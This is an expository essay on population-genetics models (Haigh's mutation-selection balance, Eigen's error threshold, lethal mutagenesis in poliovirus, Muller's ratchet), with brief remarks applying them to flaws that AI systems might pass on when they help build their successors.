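# Mutation accumulation, Muller's ratchet and error thresholds as models of inherited AI flaws

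## Mutation, selection and chance in a line of descent

Population genetics studies, mostly with mathematics, how inherited variants spread or disappear over generations. One of its oldest problems is that harmful mutations can accumulate in a line of descent under certain conditions, even though natural selection works against them. This problem now also applies to AI, because companies use their existing AI systems for part of the work of building new ones, so AI systems have lines of descent too. The question is whether such a line could get worse from one generation to the next in ways that every check misses.

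Biologists have worked on their version of this question since the 1930s, and they can say with some precision when the decay sets in. They also know that a single inspection reveals little, a point J. B. S. Haldane made in a 1937 paper (reprinted in *Selected genetic papers*, 1990). A dominant gene that raises fitness by a tenth of one per cent would spread from one carrier in 100,000 to 99 per cent of the population in 23,400 generations, which is very fast in geological terms. But an observer would have to watch at least sixteen million individuals to detect a difference that small in survival. The equations behind such results require copying with occasional errors and some process that lets certain copies leave more descendants than others, but they do not require DNA. Whether they apply to AI depends on whether their conditions hold there, so this section starts with the conditions.

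### The basic terms

A genome is an organism's complete set of hereditary instructions, written in the four chemical letters of DNA. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*, Drossel's review for physicists, gives its typical size as about a million letters for a bacterium and 3.4 billion for a human. A mutation is a change in the DNA that a cell passes on to its daughter cells. Many mutations are copying errors in which a letter is replaced by a wrong one, dropped or added.

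Mutations that have an effect are usually harmful. Haldane reasoned that a mutation that recurs at any appreciable rate has already occurred many times in the history of the species, so if it were an improvement, it would have spread through the population long ago. He allowed for exceptions when the environment changes. For instance, bean plants grown from white seeds were more fertile than their sisters from coloured seeds in good years and less fertile in bad ones.

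Drossel defines fitness as the expected number of offspring that reach adulthood, so a fit individual can still leave none by chance. Where the environment fixes the size of the population, only the ratios between fitnesses matter, so geneticists usually set the fitness of a mutation-free individual to 1 and measure others relative to it. The selection coefficient, s, is the fraction by which one mutation lowers fitness. If s is 0.02, an individual with one such mutation has fitness 0.98, and an individual with k of them has fitness 0.98^k, or (1 − s)^k in general. U is the mean number of new harmful mutations per genome per generation.

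This account treats fitness as a fixed property of the genome. Drossel warns that this is generally incorrect, because fitness also depends on climate, other species and the make-up of the population itself. She considers the simplification a good approximation over short periods or in a laboratory.

An AI lineage is a series of systems in which each helps make the next, and each such step is a generation. A flaw, the counterpart of a harmful mutation, is a heritable feature that the makers would remove if they knew of it. Fitness corresponds to the chance that developers use a system to build its successor, which is different from the system's value to people.

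Chance enters through the size of the population, N, the number of individuals that compete to leave offspring. Each generation is a finite sample of the one before, so the share of any variant wobbles from one generation to the next even when selection ignores it. Geneticists call this wobble genetic drift. Sometimes it carries a variant all the way to extinction, and sometimes to fixation, the point at which every member of the population has it. (The "effective" N in the technical literature corrects for unequal chances of reproducing.)

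Haldane gives an example from plant breeding in a later paper of the same collection. Suppose a breeder keeps lines of a self-fertilising plant, and the calculation for a very large number of lines predicts that 8 per cent of them will always remain at least partly hybrid, with two different versions of a gene. A breeder with twenty-five lines should then expect two hybrid ones, but the chance of finding none is 0.92 to the power of 25, or about 12 per cent. Purebred lines cannot produce hybrid ones by self-fertilisation, so once all twenty-five are purebred, they stay that way. Given enough time this will happen, even though the large-number calculation predicts a permanent balance.

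The last distinction is between asexual and sexual descent. An asexual parent passes on its genome as one block. Etheridge, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2007) point out in *How often does the ratchet click?* that the number of harmful mutations along any ancestral line can therefore only increase, if we ignore the rare mutations that undo earlier ones. Sexual reproduction combines parts of both parents' genomes, so a parent with many harmful mutations can have a child with fewer. The calculation that follows assumes asexual descent, which is the harder case for the population.

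### The balance in a very large population

A very large asexual population does not get steadily worse, even if no line can ever shed a mutation. The standard model, from Haigh (1978), *The accumulation of deleterious genes in a population*, has two steps per generation.

1. Selection: each newborn draws a parent at random, and the odds of drawing a parent with k mutations are proportional to (1 − s)^k.
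2. Mutation: the newborn keeps all of its parent's mutations and adds a random number of new ones, U on average.

The number of new mutations follows a Poisson distribution with mean U, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events. The probability of exactly j new mutations is e^(−U) × U^j / j!. *Mutation accumulation and fitness effects in hybridogenetic populations* uses the same formula when it sorts an infinite asexual population into classes by mutation count. With U = 0.1, about 90.5 per cent of newborns get no new mutation, 9 per cent get one, and 0.5 per cent get more than one.

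Now suppose that the mutation counts in the whole population also follow a Poisson distribution, with some mean a. The share of individuals with k mutations is then e^(−a) × a^k / k!. Selection multiplies each share by (1 − s)^k, which leaves terms proportional to [a(1 − s)]^k / k!. That is again a Poisson distribution, with the smaller mean a(1 − s). Mutation then adds an independent Poisson number with mean U, and the sum of two independent Poisson numbers is itself Poisson. So one full generation turns the mean a into

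a(1 − s) + U.

The population is in balance when this equals a. Selection then removes as mutations per head and mutation puts back U, which gives

a = U/s.

The share of individuals with no mutations at all is the k = 0 term of the distribution, e^(−U/s).

Gessler (1995), in *The constraints of finite size in asexual populations and the rate*, credits the Poisson result to Motoo Kimura and Takeo Maruyama in 1966, and the proof that it is the only equilibrium to Haigh. Etheridge and colleagues solved a continuous-time version of the model and showed that any infinite population that starts with some mutation-free members ends up at this Poisson distribution.

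If U = 0.1 and s = 0.02, about one newborn in ten has a new mutation, and each mutation reduces fitness by 2 per cent. When mutation and selection balance, the average individual carries 0.1/0.02 = 5 mutations. About two thirds of the population carry between three and six, and only e^(−5), or 0.67 per cent, carry none.

A population that starts without mutations approaches its final mean of U/s gradually. After t generations, the mean is (U/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^t], or about 2.5 mutations after 34 generations, 4.3 after 100 and 4.9 after 200. Lansch‐Justen, Cusseddu and colleagues (2022) use nearly the same formula in *The extinction time under mutational meltdown driven by high mutation rates* to model drugs that kill viruses by raising their mutation rate. They count mutations after reproduction instead of after mutation, so their final mean is U(1 − s)/s, which would be 4.9 instead of 5 in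 the example.

### What the mutations cost

The average fitness of the population follows from the same distribution. Adding up (1 − s)^k over all the classes, each weighted by its Poisson share, gives e^(−as), and since as = U at balance, mean fitness is

e^(−U).

The selection coefficient has dropped out. Geneticists call the shortfall, 1 − e^(−U), the mutation load, and with U = 0.1 it is 9.5 per cent whether each mutation is a disaster or a trifle:

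| Fitness cost per mutation (s), with U = 0.1 | Mean mutations per individual | Share with none | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 82% | 0.905 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 37% | 0.905 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.67% | 0.905 |
| 0.005 | 20 | about 2 in a billion | 0.905 |

Mild mutations reduce fitness by as much in total as severe ones because they last longer. The number of descendants of a new mutant shrinks, relative to the rest of the population, by a factor of 1 − s per generation, so a mutation persists for about 1/s generations on average. A mutation that halves fitness lasts about two generations, and one that reduces it by 2 per cent lasts about fifty. Multiplying the loss per generation by the number of generations gives the same total in each case.

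Haldane reached the result in 1937 with the same kind of calculation, for organisms with two copies of each gene. He argued that, at equilibrium, selection must remove a harmful gene as fast as mutation produces it. For a dominant gene that arises once per million copies, he found two affected individuals per million if the gene is lethal and two per thousand if it lowers fitness by a thousandth. The loss to the species is two parts in a million in both cases. Across all genes, he found that the logarithm of the fitness of the mutation-free type equals the sum of the harmful mutation rates (doubled for dominant genes, because each individual has two copies that can mutate). From the mutation rates then known for fruit flies, he put their load at about 4 per cent. He guessed that ridding humans of every seriously harmful gene might gain them something of the order of 10 per cent. He presented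 both figures as rough, which they were even by the standards of the time.

The factor e^(−U) can also be derived without using the fitness of the mutants, which is why it does not depend on s. Only mutation-free individuals can produce mutation-free offspring, so this class has to replace itself. A fraction e^(−U) of its offspring escape new mutations. For the class to hold its share of the population, its members must therefore out-reproduce the average by a factor of e^U, so average fitness is e^(−U) of theirs. In the example, a mutation-free individual leaves 1.105 offspring for every one that the average individual leaves, and 90.5 per cent of those are mutation-free, so the class replaces itself (1.105 × 0.905 = 1).

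Willensdorfer, Bürger and Nowak (2007), in *Phenotypic Mutation Rates and the Abundance of Abnormal Proteins in Yeast*, relied on this in a computer model of evolving yeast cells. They set the fitness of every cell with a harmful new mutation to zero, and this did not change the mutation rates that evolved. The rate settled at about one harmful mutation per billion codons (the three-letter units of a gene) per replication. Over the 2.8 million codons in the yeast genome, that is a load of 0.28 per cent.

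The load measures fitness relative to an ideal type, so a population can carry a load without shrinking. Haldane pointed out that the average fitness of any lasting species, counted as replacements per individual, must stay extremely close to 1, since an average of 1.01 would multiply the population by about 21,000 in a thousand generations. The mutation-free type must therefore have a fitness a little above 1.

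*Does Mutation Rate Depend on Itself?* describes two limits on the result. The result holds for both sexual and asexual populations as long as the effects of different mutations do not interact, and it assumes that U is constant. The calculation becomes more complicated if individuals in poor condition also make more copying errors, which could happen in any lineage whose members do the copying themselves.

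### Harm that stays level

In this infinite population, then, harm persists but does not grow. The average individual in the example carries five mutations after a thousand generations and still carries five after a million. Every line keeps picking up mutations, but the heavily loaded lines die out and the descendants of lightly loaded individuals replace them.

In the model at balance, each mutation that an individual carries has a probability s, here 2 per cent, of being new in that generation. Going back along a line of descent, ancestors therefore carry on average 2 per cent fewer mutations with each generation. About 99 of every 100 living individuals had an ancestor 300 generations ago with no mutations. Likewise, nearly the whole population 300 generations from now will descend from the 0.67 per cent of individuals who have no mutations today.

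The balance depends on that small class and can fail in several ways, one of which is too high an error rate. In the model above, each further mutation lowers fitness again, so a mutation-free class survives at any error rate, though it may be very small. But if the damage levels off after the first few mutations, the best type has only a limited advantage, and an error rate above a certain level, called the error threshold, cancels it.

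The balance can also fail because the population is too small. A share of 0.67 per cent means 67 clean individuals in a population of 10,000 but fewer than one in a population of 100. Gessler showed that a population cannot reach the balance when the expected number of clean individuals, N × e^(−U/s), is below 1. Even a class with several members can die out by chance, like the breeder's hybrid lines, and an asexual population cannot rebuild it. This repeated loss is called Muller's ratchet.

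Haldane's proof holds only if a mutation does enough harm for selection to keep it rare. In a finite population, drift can carry a very slightly harmful mutation to fixation almost as if it were harmless.

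## The error threshold: when copying is too inaccurate for selection

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen studied a population in which one sequence copies itself faster than all the others. Its mutants are all equally slow, so unlike in Haigh's model, only the first mutation does any harm. Eigen found that above a certain error rate, selection cannot keep the best sequence, however large the population is.

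Eigen was interested in the origin of life, so the individuals in his model were molecules. Drossel describes the set-up as a tank in which chain-like molecules copy themselves while a constant flow brings in building blocks and carries off the products. A molecule's fitness is the rate at which it produces copies.

### Eigen's condition

The model has four quantities:

- L is the length of the best sequence, the "master sequence", in symbols.
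- q is the probability that any one symbol is correct in the copy.
- Q is the probability that the whole copy is correct. Errors at different positions are independent, so Q = q^L.
- σ (sigma) is the superiority of the master, the number of copies it makes for every copy that an average mutant makes.

Let x be the master's share of the population. In one generation the masters make σx copies, of which σQx are correct, and the mutants make 1 − x. A mutant could in principle turn back into the master through exactly the right error, but in a long sequence this is so unlikely that the derivation leaves it out. The master's share in the next generation is then

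σQx / (σx + 1 − x).

At balance this equals x, which means that σx + 1 − x = σQ, and so

x = (σQ − 1) / (σ − 1).

The master's share is positive only if σQ is greater than 1, and the error rate at which σQ equals 1 is the error threshold. The master makes σ copies for every one that a mutant makes, and on average more than one of those σ copies must be accurate. If σQ is 0.8, a rare master loses about a fifth of its share every generation until it disappears.

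The condition can also be written with U, the mean number of errors per copy, which here is L(1 − q). Since Q is close to e^(−U), the threshold lies at U = ln σ. Below it, the average fitness is e^(−U) times that of the master, the same load that Haldane found. Above it, the average stays at the mutants' level, because further errors only turn mutants into other, equally fit mutants.

### The longest sequence that selection can keep

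For a given accuracy, the condition limits the length of the master. If q^L must be greater than 1/σ, taking logarithms gives a maximum length of about

ln σ / (1 − q).

With a superiority of 10 and one error per 10,000 symbols, the limit is 2.303/0.0001, or about 23,000 symbols. Doubling the superiority to 20 adds only about 7,000, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the superiority. Halving the error rate instead doubles the limit to about 46,000. Better copying therefore raises the limit on inherited information far more than stronger selection does.

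| Length (σ = 10, one error per 10,000 symbols) | Perfect copies | Master's share at balance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 89% |
| 5,000 | 61% | 56% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 30% |
| 20,000 | 14% | 4% |
| 23,000 | 10% | 0.03% |
| 25,000 | 8% | 0 |

The master sequence becomes rare long before it disappears, although biologists call its loss an error catastrophe, which suggests a sudden collapse. In *Quasispecies Made Simple*, Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005) compare the loss to a walk from the mountains down to the plains. Just below the threshold, nearly every individual is a mutant, and the population is a cloud of variants around the master. Eigen and his colleague Peter Schuster called such a cloud a quasispecies.

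L includes only the symbols that matter. Bull and colleagues cite a study of a hypothetical early organism made of RNA, the chemical relative of DNA that some viruses use for their genomes. According to the study, the organism could have had a substantially larger genome than researchers had thought, partly because many changes to working RNA molecules have no effect. Computers copy files almost without error, so the formula sets no practical limit on literal copies of an AI model, but a successor can also inherit in less exact ways.

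### Landscapes with and without a threshold

A fitness landscape assigns a fitness to each sequence. In Eigen's landscape, which much of the later literature also used, one sequence has high fitness and all the others share the same lower fitness. Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, complains that readers took this landscape's error threshold to be a general prediction. Whether a threshold exists, and where, depends on the landscape. Wilke supports this point with Thomas Wiehe's 1997 comparison of fitness functions, among other work.

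Haigh's model has no error threshold because it has no plain, and adding a plain creates one. Suppose that each mutation reduces fitness by 2 per cent, but that the harm stops after 34 mutations, when fitness has fallen to about half. Further mutations do not reduce the fitness of individuals on the plain, so the mutation-free class survives only if e^(−U) is greater than a half, which requires U to be below about 0.69. If the harm stops after four mutations, at a fitness of 0.92, the threshold is only 0.08. A population with U = 0.1 would then lose its mutation-free class, which it would keep indefinitely in Haigh's model. The threshold therefore depends on the best type's total advantage over the plain, and is lower when that advantage is smaller.

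A landscape can also lack a threshold because mutants die. In Drossel's example, having more than a fixed number of mutations is always fatal, so the population cannot move past that number. Wilke argued that viruses cannot have an error threshold in Eigen's sense because they have many lethal mutations. He relied on a 1993 proof by Günter Wagner and Peter Krall that a threshold requires the complete absence of lethal genotypes.

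Takeuchi and Hogeweg disagreed in *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants* (2007). They found that populations lose the fittest genotype at error rates far below those of random copying, whether or not some mutants are lethal. They also found that a high share of lethal mutants creates a threshold in a landscape like Haigh's, which otherwise has none.

Eigen's condition gives some support to their first point. Suppose that errors at certain positions kill any sequence, master or mutant. Both types then lose the same fraction of their offspring, so the master's relative advantage does not change, and mutants with errors at other positions can still displace it. The master avoids this only if all its mutants die, because then it has no competitors.

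The size of the population matters much less. With the figures in the table, a population of 1,000 would contain on average 0.3 masters at a length of 23,000, so chance would remove the master somewhat before σQ reached 1. For the population to contain ten masters on average, the sequence could be at most about 22,200 symbols long, which is only slightly shorter. Wilke, citing 1989 work by Martin Nowak and Schuster, also notes that the position of the threshold depends only weakly on population size. Even an infinite population has an error threshold, whereas the chance losses of Muller's ratchet happen only in finite populations.

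Bull and colleagues discuss two further complications, back mutation and recombination. If mutants can mutate back into the master, the master never quite disappears, but when back mutation is rare the result is almost the same as without it. Recombination can rebuild the master from damaged copies, but near the threshold almost every partner is a mutant, so it can also break up the few masters that remain. In some models, recombination lowers the mutation rate at which the threshold occurs.

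### Losing the best type without dying out

A population that crosses the error threshold loses its best type, but it can survive. Bull and colleagues illustrate this with two types. Type A leaves 3 offspring and type B leaves 2, but a fraction 2m of A's offspring mutate, compared with m of B's. Mutant offspring of A become B, and mutant offspring of B die. Each A parent therefore leaves 3(1 − 2m) unmutated offspring, and each B parent leaves 2(1 − m).

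At m = 0.1 these numbers are 2.4 for A and 1.8 for B, and A persists. At m = 0.25 both are 1.5, which is the error threshold. Above it B replaces A, even though B is less fertile. The population keeps growing until m reaches 0.5, where B only just replaces itself, so someone tracking only whether the population survived would not notice the threshold.

Extinction can also come first. If A leaves 1.5 offspring and B leaves 1.1, both numbers fall below 1 once m exceeds one sixth, and the population dies out before B can displace A. This can happen because the error threshold depends on how the types compare with each other, while extinction depends on whether any of them can replace itself.

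Wilke adds that Eigen's model usually holds population size constant, so the modeled population cannot go extinct. Biologists call this soft selection. Under hard selection, a population with low average fitness shrinks.

### Poliovirus and ribavirin

RNA viruses are a natural place to look for a threshold because they copy themselves inaccurately. *Increased Fidelity Reduces Poliovirus Fitness and Virulence under Selective Pressure in Mice* puts their error rate at one per 1,000 to 100,000 symbols. The antiviral drug ribavirin resembles two of the building blocks of RNA, so the virus's copying enzyme builds it into new genomes. The drug then causes errors the next time the enzyme copies those genomes.

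Crotty, Cameron and Andino (2001), in *RNA virus error catastrophe*, tested the effect on poliovirus. They grew the virus in cells with different doses of ribavirin, counted the mutations, and put the viral RNA into fresh cells to measure how well it could still start an infection. After a single round of infection, a dose that raised the number of mutations 9.7-fold destroyed 99.3 per cent of the RNA's infectivity. A lower dose, which produced slightly more than four times the normal number of mutations, destroyed 95 per cent. They concluded that poliovirus normally lives at the edge of viability and that ribavirin pushes it into an error catastrophe.

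There is good evidence that the mutations did the damage. virology.ws' *Pushing viruses over the error threshold* describes a strain of poliovirus that became resistant after growing in rising doses of ribavirin. The strain has a single change in its copying enzyme and makes fewer errors than its parent even without the drug. More accurate copying probably wouldn't protect the virus if ribavirin worked mainly in some other way. How the drug works in patients is less clear. *Lethal Mutagenesis of RNA Viruses and Approved Drugs with Antiviral Mutagenic Activity* lists several other effects, including some on the immune response, and describes ribavirin's mechanism as still largely elusive.

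But the experiment did not show an error catastrophe in Eigen's sense, in which a fitter type loses out to a less fit one over many generations. The team measured damaged genomes after a single round of infection.

The measurements also show no sudden collapse in infectivity. The poliovirus genome has about 7,400 symbols, so the average genome went from roughly 1.6 mutations to 7 at the lower dose and 15 at the higher one. The first roughly five extra mutations cut infectivity to a twentieth, and the next eight cut it by a further factor of seven. If every mutation had the same chance of killing the genome, each one would reduce infectivity by the same factor. The measured decline is no steeper than that, and it slows towards the end.

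Bull and colleagues wrote in 2005 that no experiment had yet demonstrated an error threshold. Wilke thought the name was wrong for what such drugs do, and that the confusion could lead to poor treatment decisions.

Extinction through a raised mutation rate is better called lethal mutagenesis. Bull, Sanjuán and Wilke (2007) developed a separate theory for it in *Theory of lethal mutagenesis for viruses*. A virus is certain to die out if each genotype produces, on average, less than one descendant that goes on to infect a new cell.

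The mutation rate alone does not determine when this happens. Suppose that an infected cell would lead to 100 new infections without harmful mutations. At balance, mutation reduces this to 100 × e^(−U), which falls below 1 when U exceeds 4.6. If the immune system has already reduced the 100 to 10, U only has to exceed 2.3. *Mutation Induced Extinction in Finite Populations* (Wylie and Shakhnovich, 2012) points out that population size matters too, because selection is weaker in small populations and they go extinct sooner.

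Bull, Sanjuán and Wilke also found that in a large population the genomes evolve in the same way whether the population is shrinking or stable. There is no runaway build-up of mutations before extinction, so sequencing the genomes alone would not reveal that the virus is dying out; researchers would also need to know how many descendants succeed.

In these models mutation only does damage, but in real lineages it sometimes brings improvements. The New York Times (2010) reported on an experiment at the University of Texas with T7, a virus that infects bacteria. The researchers knew the virus well enough to make precise predictions about the effects of a mutagenic drug, and they expected the virus to decline. After 200 generations with the drug, it was replicating 90 per cent faster than its ancestors.

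A virus might also escape by evolving a genome that mutations damage less. O'Dea, Keller and Wilke (2010) modeled this in *Does Mutational Robustness Inhibit Extinction by Lethal Mutagenesis in Viral Populations?* and found that it is unlikely to raise the lethal mutation rate by much.

### Proofreading and longer genomes

Eigen's formula implies that a lineage can maintain a longer genome if it copies more accurately. Coronaviruses fit this prediction well. Their genomes have about 30,000 symbols, four times as many as poliovirus, so they need about a quarter of poliovirus's error rate per symbol to have the same number of errors per copy. Unlike most RNA viruses, they have an enzyme that removes wrong symbols during copying.

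Virologists have tested the proofreading enzyme by disabling it in the SARS coronavirus and adding a mutagenic drug, 5-fluorouracil. The virus without proofreading accumulated 16 times as many mutations as the virus with it, and the drug inhibited it more strongly. This shows that proofreading protects a long genome, but not that the genome became long because of proofreading.

Cells have more elaborate proofreading and repair systems. Drossel notes that across organisms, the mutation rate in the coding parts of the genome seems never to be much higher than one per generation and is often far lower. A considerable fraction of offspring therefore always has unchanged genes.

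Accuracy also has drawbacks. Repair takes energy, and a more accurate copier produces fewer variants for selection to work on. Poliovirus with a more accurate copying enzyme was less fit and less virulent in mice (*Increased Fidelity Reduces Poliovirus Fitness and Virulence under Selective Pressure in Mice*).

### Survival of the flattest

In the example with types A and B, the type that mutation harmed less won at high mutation rates. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* treats the error catastrophe in general as a case of selection for robustness to mutation. The effect is called "survival of the flattest" because the fitness landscape is flat around a robust type, meaning that most mutants are nearly as good as their parent.

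Wilke and four colleagues demonstrated it in 2001 with digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. They bred two populations from each of 40 ancestors under the same conditions, except that one population had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the main type from the low-mutation population copied itself more than one and a half times as fast as the main type from the high-mutation population. The researchers then had the two types in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the faster type won when mutations were rare, and the slower type won once mutations were common enough.

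The effect can occur in small populations. Wilke describes a later study by Iñaki Comas and colleagues in which flatter types consistently outcompeted fitter ones at high mutation rates in populations of only 250 digital organisms.

A formula from Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, shows how large the handicap of a narrow peak can be. Harris considers bell-shaped fitness peaks in a space of d dimensions, with mutations that move offspring a random distance in any direction. Let v be the squared ratio of the typical size of a mutation to the width of the peak. The long-run growth rate of a population on the peak is then the height of the peak multiplied by

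[2 / (2 + v + √(v² + 4v))]^(d/2).

With ten dimensions and v = 0.1, the population grows at 21 per cent of the rate of the best type. On a peak about three times as wide, where v = 0.01, it grows at 61 per cent. A population on the wide peak therefore outgrows one on the narrow peak even if the wide peak is only 35 per cent as high.

A landscape can have several thresholds, and a population may skip some of its fitness levels. Bull and colleagues calculated an example with 40 positions and four levels: no mutations, 1 to 4, 5 to 14, and 15 to 31. As the mutation rate rises, the population drops from the first level straight to the third and later to the fourth. The second level is never stable, because it is too narrow for the small advantage it offers.

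In 2005 Wilke knew of no experiment that had shown such effects unequivocally in real viruses. Harris cites as confirmation virus experiments published in 2007 by Rafael Sanjuán and colleagues. But Harris does not expect this formula to hold for AI systems that design their successors. It requires mutations to be equally likely in both directions. Design changes are directed and practically never return to an earlier program, so there is no reason to expect a steady state.

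## Muller's ratchet: losing the best class by chance

An infinite population loses its best type only above the error threshold, but a finite asexual population can lose it at any mutation rate. Its best members may be few, and they may all fail to leave an unmutated child. The geneticist Hermann Muller pointed this out in 1964, in a paper on the benefits of recombination.

Gabriel, Lynch and Bürger (1993) restate Muller's argument in *Muller's Ratchet and Mutational Meltdowns*. The individuals with the fewest harmful mutations form the least-loaded class. Once chance has removed this class, an asexual population cannot rebuild it. The class with one more mutation then becomes the best, and sooner or later chance removes it too.

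Joseph Felsenstein named this process Muller's ratchet in 1974, after the tool that turns in only one direction. Each loss of the least-loaded class is one click of the ratchet. Biologists have used the ratchet to explain why asexual lineages rarely last long and why the Y chromosome, most of which does not recombine, has degenerated.

After a click, every individual has at least one more mutation than the old best class had, but it need not be the same mutation. One individual may have a damaged copy of one gene and its neighbour a damaged copy of another. Between them they still have an intact copy of every gene, but without recombination no descendant can inherit the intact copies of both damaged genes.

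### Haigh's model as an algorithm

A short computer program can simulate Haigh's model for a finite population. For each of the N members of the next generation, the program chooses a parent with probability proportional to (1 − s)^k, where k is the parent's number of mutations, and then adds a Poisson number of new mutations with mean U. Both steps are the same as in an infinite population, but each generation is now a sample of N draws, so the size of every class fluctuates.

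At balance the least-loaded class makes up a share e^(−U/s) of the population, so its usual size is

n0 = N × e^(−U/s).

The actual size wanders around n0, and the ratchet clicks if it ever reaches zero.

With U = 0.1 and s = 0.02, a click eventually raises the average number of mutations from 5 to 6. Average fitness falls from 90.5 per cent to 88.7 per cent of that of the original mutation-free type, and after ten clicks it is 74 per cent. But selection in the model depends only on how individuals compare with each other, and clicks eventually leave those comparisons as they were. A biologist who compared only living individuals would find a population in normal balance throughout, and would need a preserved ancestor to detect the decline.

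### The model's assumptions

Metzger and Eule (2013) state several of the model's assumptions in *Distribution of the Fittest Individuals and the Rate of Muller's Ratchet*, and the rest follow from the algorithm.

1. The population always has N members, however many mutations they carry. Gabriel and colleagues object that this is hard to square with the idea that the mutations are harmful. If the population can shrink, the decay may speed up.
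2. Reproduction is asexual, and each child inherits the whole genome of one parent.
3. No mutation reverses an earlier one, compensates for it or improves fitness in any other way. Metzger and Eule justify ignoring exact reversals on the grounds that the genome is very long, so a new mutation is unlikely to hit a site that has already changed.
4. Every mutation lowers fitness by the same fraction s, whatever other mutations the individual has.
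5. U is the same for all individuals and never changes, and there are always more sites that can mutate.
6. The environment is constant, so a mutation that is harmful now is equally harmful later.
7. An individual's chances of reproducing depend on its true number of mutations. No mutation is hidden from selection.

Metzger and Eule simulated a version of the ratchet in which individuals are born and die one at a time, and it clicked at the same rate as with discrete generations.

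### How often it clicks

The speed of the ratchet varies enormously with s. The table shows three populations with N = 10,000 and U = 0.1. In an infinite population, all three would have the same average fitness.

| s | Mean mutations at balance (U/s) | n0 | γ | n0 × s | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.45 | 0.005 | very frequent |
| 0.02 | 5 | 67 | 0.72 | 1.3 | regular |
| 0.05 | 2 | 1,350 | 0.29 | 68 | almost never |

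At s = 0.01, the balance would require half an individual in the least-loaded class, so the population never reaches it. At any time, the best class is a handful of individuals that happen to carry fewer mutations than the rest, and they soon disappear.

At s = 0.02 the class has about 67 members, and the probability of losing all of them in a single generation is about e^(−67). The class is more likely to be lost through chance declines over many generations. Sampling changes its size by about 8 individuals per generation, up or down. Selection takes roughly 1/s, or 50, generations to correct a deviation, and in that time the random changes add up to about 58 individuals, nearly the whole class.

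The correction is weak as well as slow. Etheridge and colleagues derived an approximation for how average fitness responds when the least-loaded class shrinks. If the class falls to half its usual size, the average individual ends up with about 0.3 more mutations. The least-loaded individuals then have a slightly larger advantage, and their number grows by about 0.6 per cent per generation. In a class of 34, that growth adds a fifth of an individual per generation, while chance changes the number by about six.

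At s = 0.05 the same calculation gives a random change of about 165 individuals, or 12 per cent of the class, over the 20 generations that selection needs. A click would therefore require a very unlikely run of losses.

After each click, another is less likely for a while because the new best class is still large. Haigh assumed that this class starts at the size it had as the second-best class, which is about 340 individuals at s = 0.02. Over about 80 generations, mutation and selection reduce it to 1.6 times its usual size, or about 107. It then fluctuates around 67 for a longer period, until it is lost by chance.

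Etheridge and colleagues summarise the effect of all three parameters in one number,

γ = U / (s × ln(NU)).

The usual size of the best class, n0, is then N/(NU)^γ. Their proposed rule of thumb is that clicks are exponentially rare when γ is below 0.5. When γ is between 0.5 and 1, the number of clicks in N generations follows a power law, (NU)^γ, so the average time between clicks is proportional to n0. Haigh had already seen this in simulations where n0 was between 1 and about 25. When γ is above 1 and NU is large, n0 is less than one individual, and the approximations behind the rule no longer work.

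The change at γ = 0.5 was fairly abrupt in their simulations, but if NU is very large, the ratchet is still extremely slow at 0.5 and speeds up only at higher values of γ.

The effect of population size also depends on γ. At s = 0.02, doubling the population roughly doubles the time between clicks, because n0 doubles. When clicks are rare, the time grows exponentially with N. Bräutigam and Smerlak (2021), in *Diffusion approximations in population genetics and the rate of Muller's ratchet*, derived a formula for the dominant factor in this growth. For s = 0.05, the factor is about 18 billion when N = 10,000 and about 130,000 when N = 5,000. A population that is practically safe from the ratchet may therefore lose most of its protection if it shrinks by half.

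### Why there is no exact formula

Haigh's model has three parameters and two steps, but nobody has found an exact formula for how often the ratchet clicks. In *Fluctuations of fitness distributions and the rate of Muller's ratchet*, Neher and Shraiman (2012) attribute the difficulty to a delay.

Whether the least-loaded class grows or shrinks depends on the population's average fitness. Most individuals carry several more mutations than this class and descend from its earlier members. When the class shrinks, it produces fewer mutants, so the class with one extra mutation shrinks a little later, then the class with two, and so on. The shortage takes around 1/s generations or longer to reach most of the population. Average fitness only then falls enough to give the least-loaded individuals a larger advantage. The class may have disappeared by then, so the delay speeds up the ratchet.

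A formula for the click rate must therefore include the recent history of the class as well as its current size. Etheridge and colleagues encountered the same problem in another form. The change in the average number of mutations depends on the variance, the change in the variance depends on the skewness, and each further equation contains a new unknown.

The delay also helps explain why n0 alone does not determine the click rate. Neher and Shraiman, following a 2008 result by Kavita Jain, show that the relevant quantity is n0 × s. If two populations each have 67 individuals in the best class, selection responds more slowly in the one with the smaller s, so random changes have longer to accumulate there. When n0 × s is much larger than 1, clicks are exponentially rare.

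This largely agrees with the rule based on γ. At γ = 0.5, n0 × s equals 2√(NU)/ln(NU), which is about 9 when NU is 1,000 but 145 when NU is a million. Clicks are rare at values as high as 145, so the boundary moves to a higher γ in such populations.

Good approximations exist for the ratchet's rate. Neher and Shraiman calculated the most likely path by which the least-loaded class dies out, including the delayed response of average fitness, and obtained a rate that matches simulations over a wide range of parameters. Metzger and Eule simplified the population to two classes, the least-loaded individuals and everyone else, and assigned the second class an average fitness. This works very well when clicks are rare, because the population has time to settle after each one. It is less accurate when U/s is large and individuals in the second class differ greatly.

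### When only rank counts

The problem is easier if selection ignores how much better one individual is than another. Igelbrink, Smadi and Wakolbinger (2025), in *The tournament ratchet's clicktime process, and metastability in a Moran model*, study a version in which individuals compete in pairs. The one with fewer mutations has the same advantage, s, whether the difference is one mutation or twenty. Choosing the AI model with the higher benchmark score from a pair, whatever the margin, is selection of this kind.

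Let x be the share of the least-loaded class. Its members gain from contests with everyone else, which increases x at the rate s × x × (1 − x). Mutation removes members at the rate U × x. The two are equal when

x = 1 − U/s.

The ratio of mutation to selection, ρ = U/s, therefore has to be below 1. If it is higher, the least-loaded class shrinks even in an infinite population.

Haigh's model has no such limit. With U = 0.1 and s = 0.02, U/s is 5, and a population of 10,000 still has 67 individuals in the best class. They are on average five mutations ahead of the others, and each mutation lowers fitness by 2 per cent, so their advantage is about 10 per cent, enough to offset the 10 per cent of their offspring that mutate. If only rank counts, their advantage is never more than 2 per cent, however many mutations ahead they are. The best class then declines for the same reason as in Eigen's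 model, where the master sequence also has a limited advantage over all its mutants.

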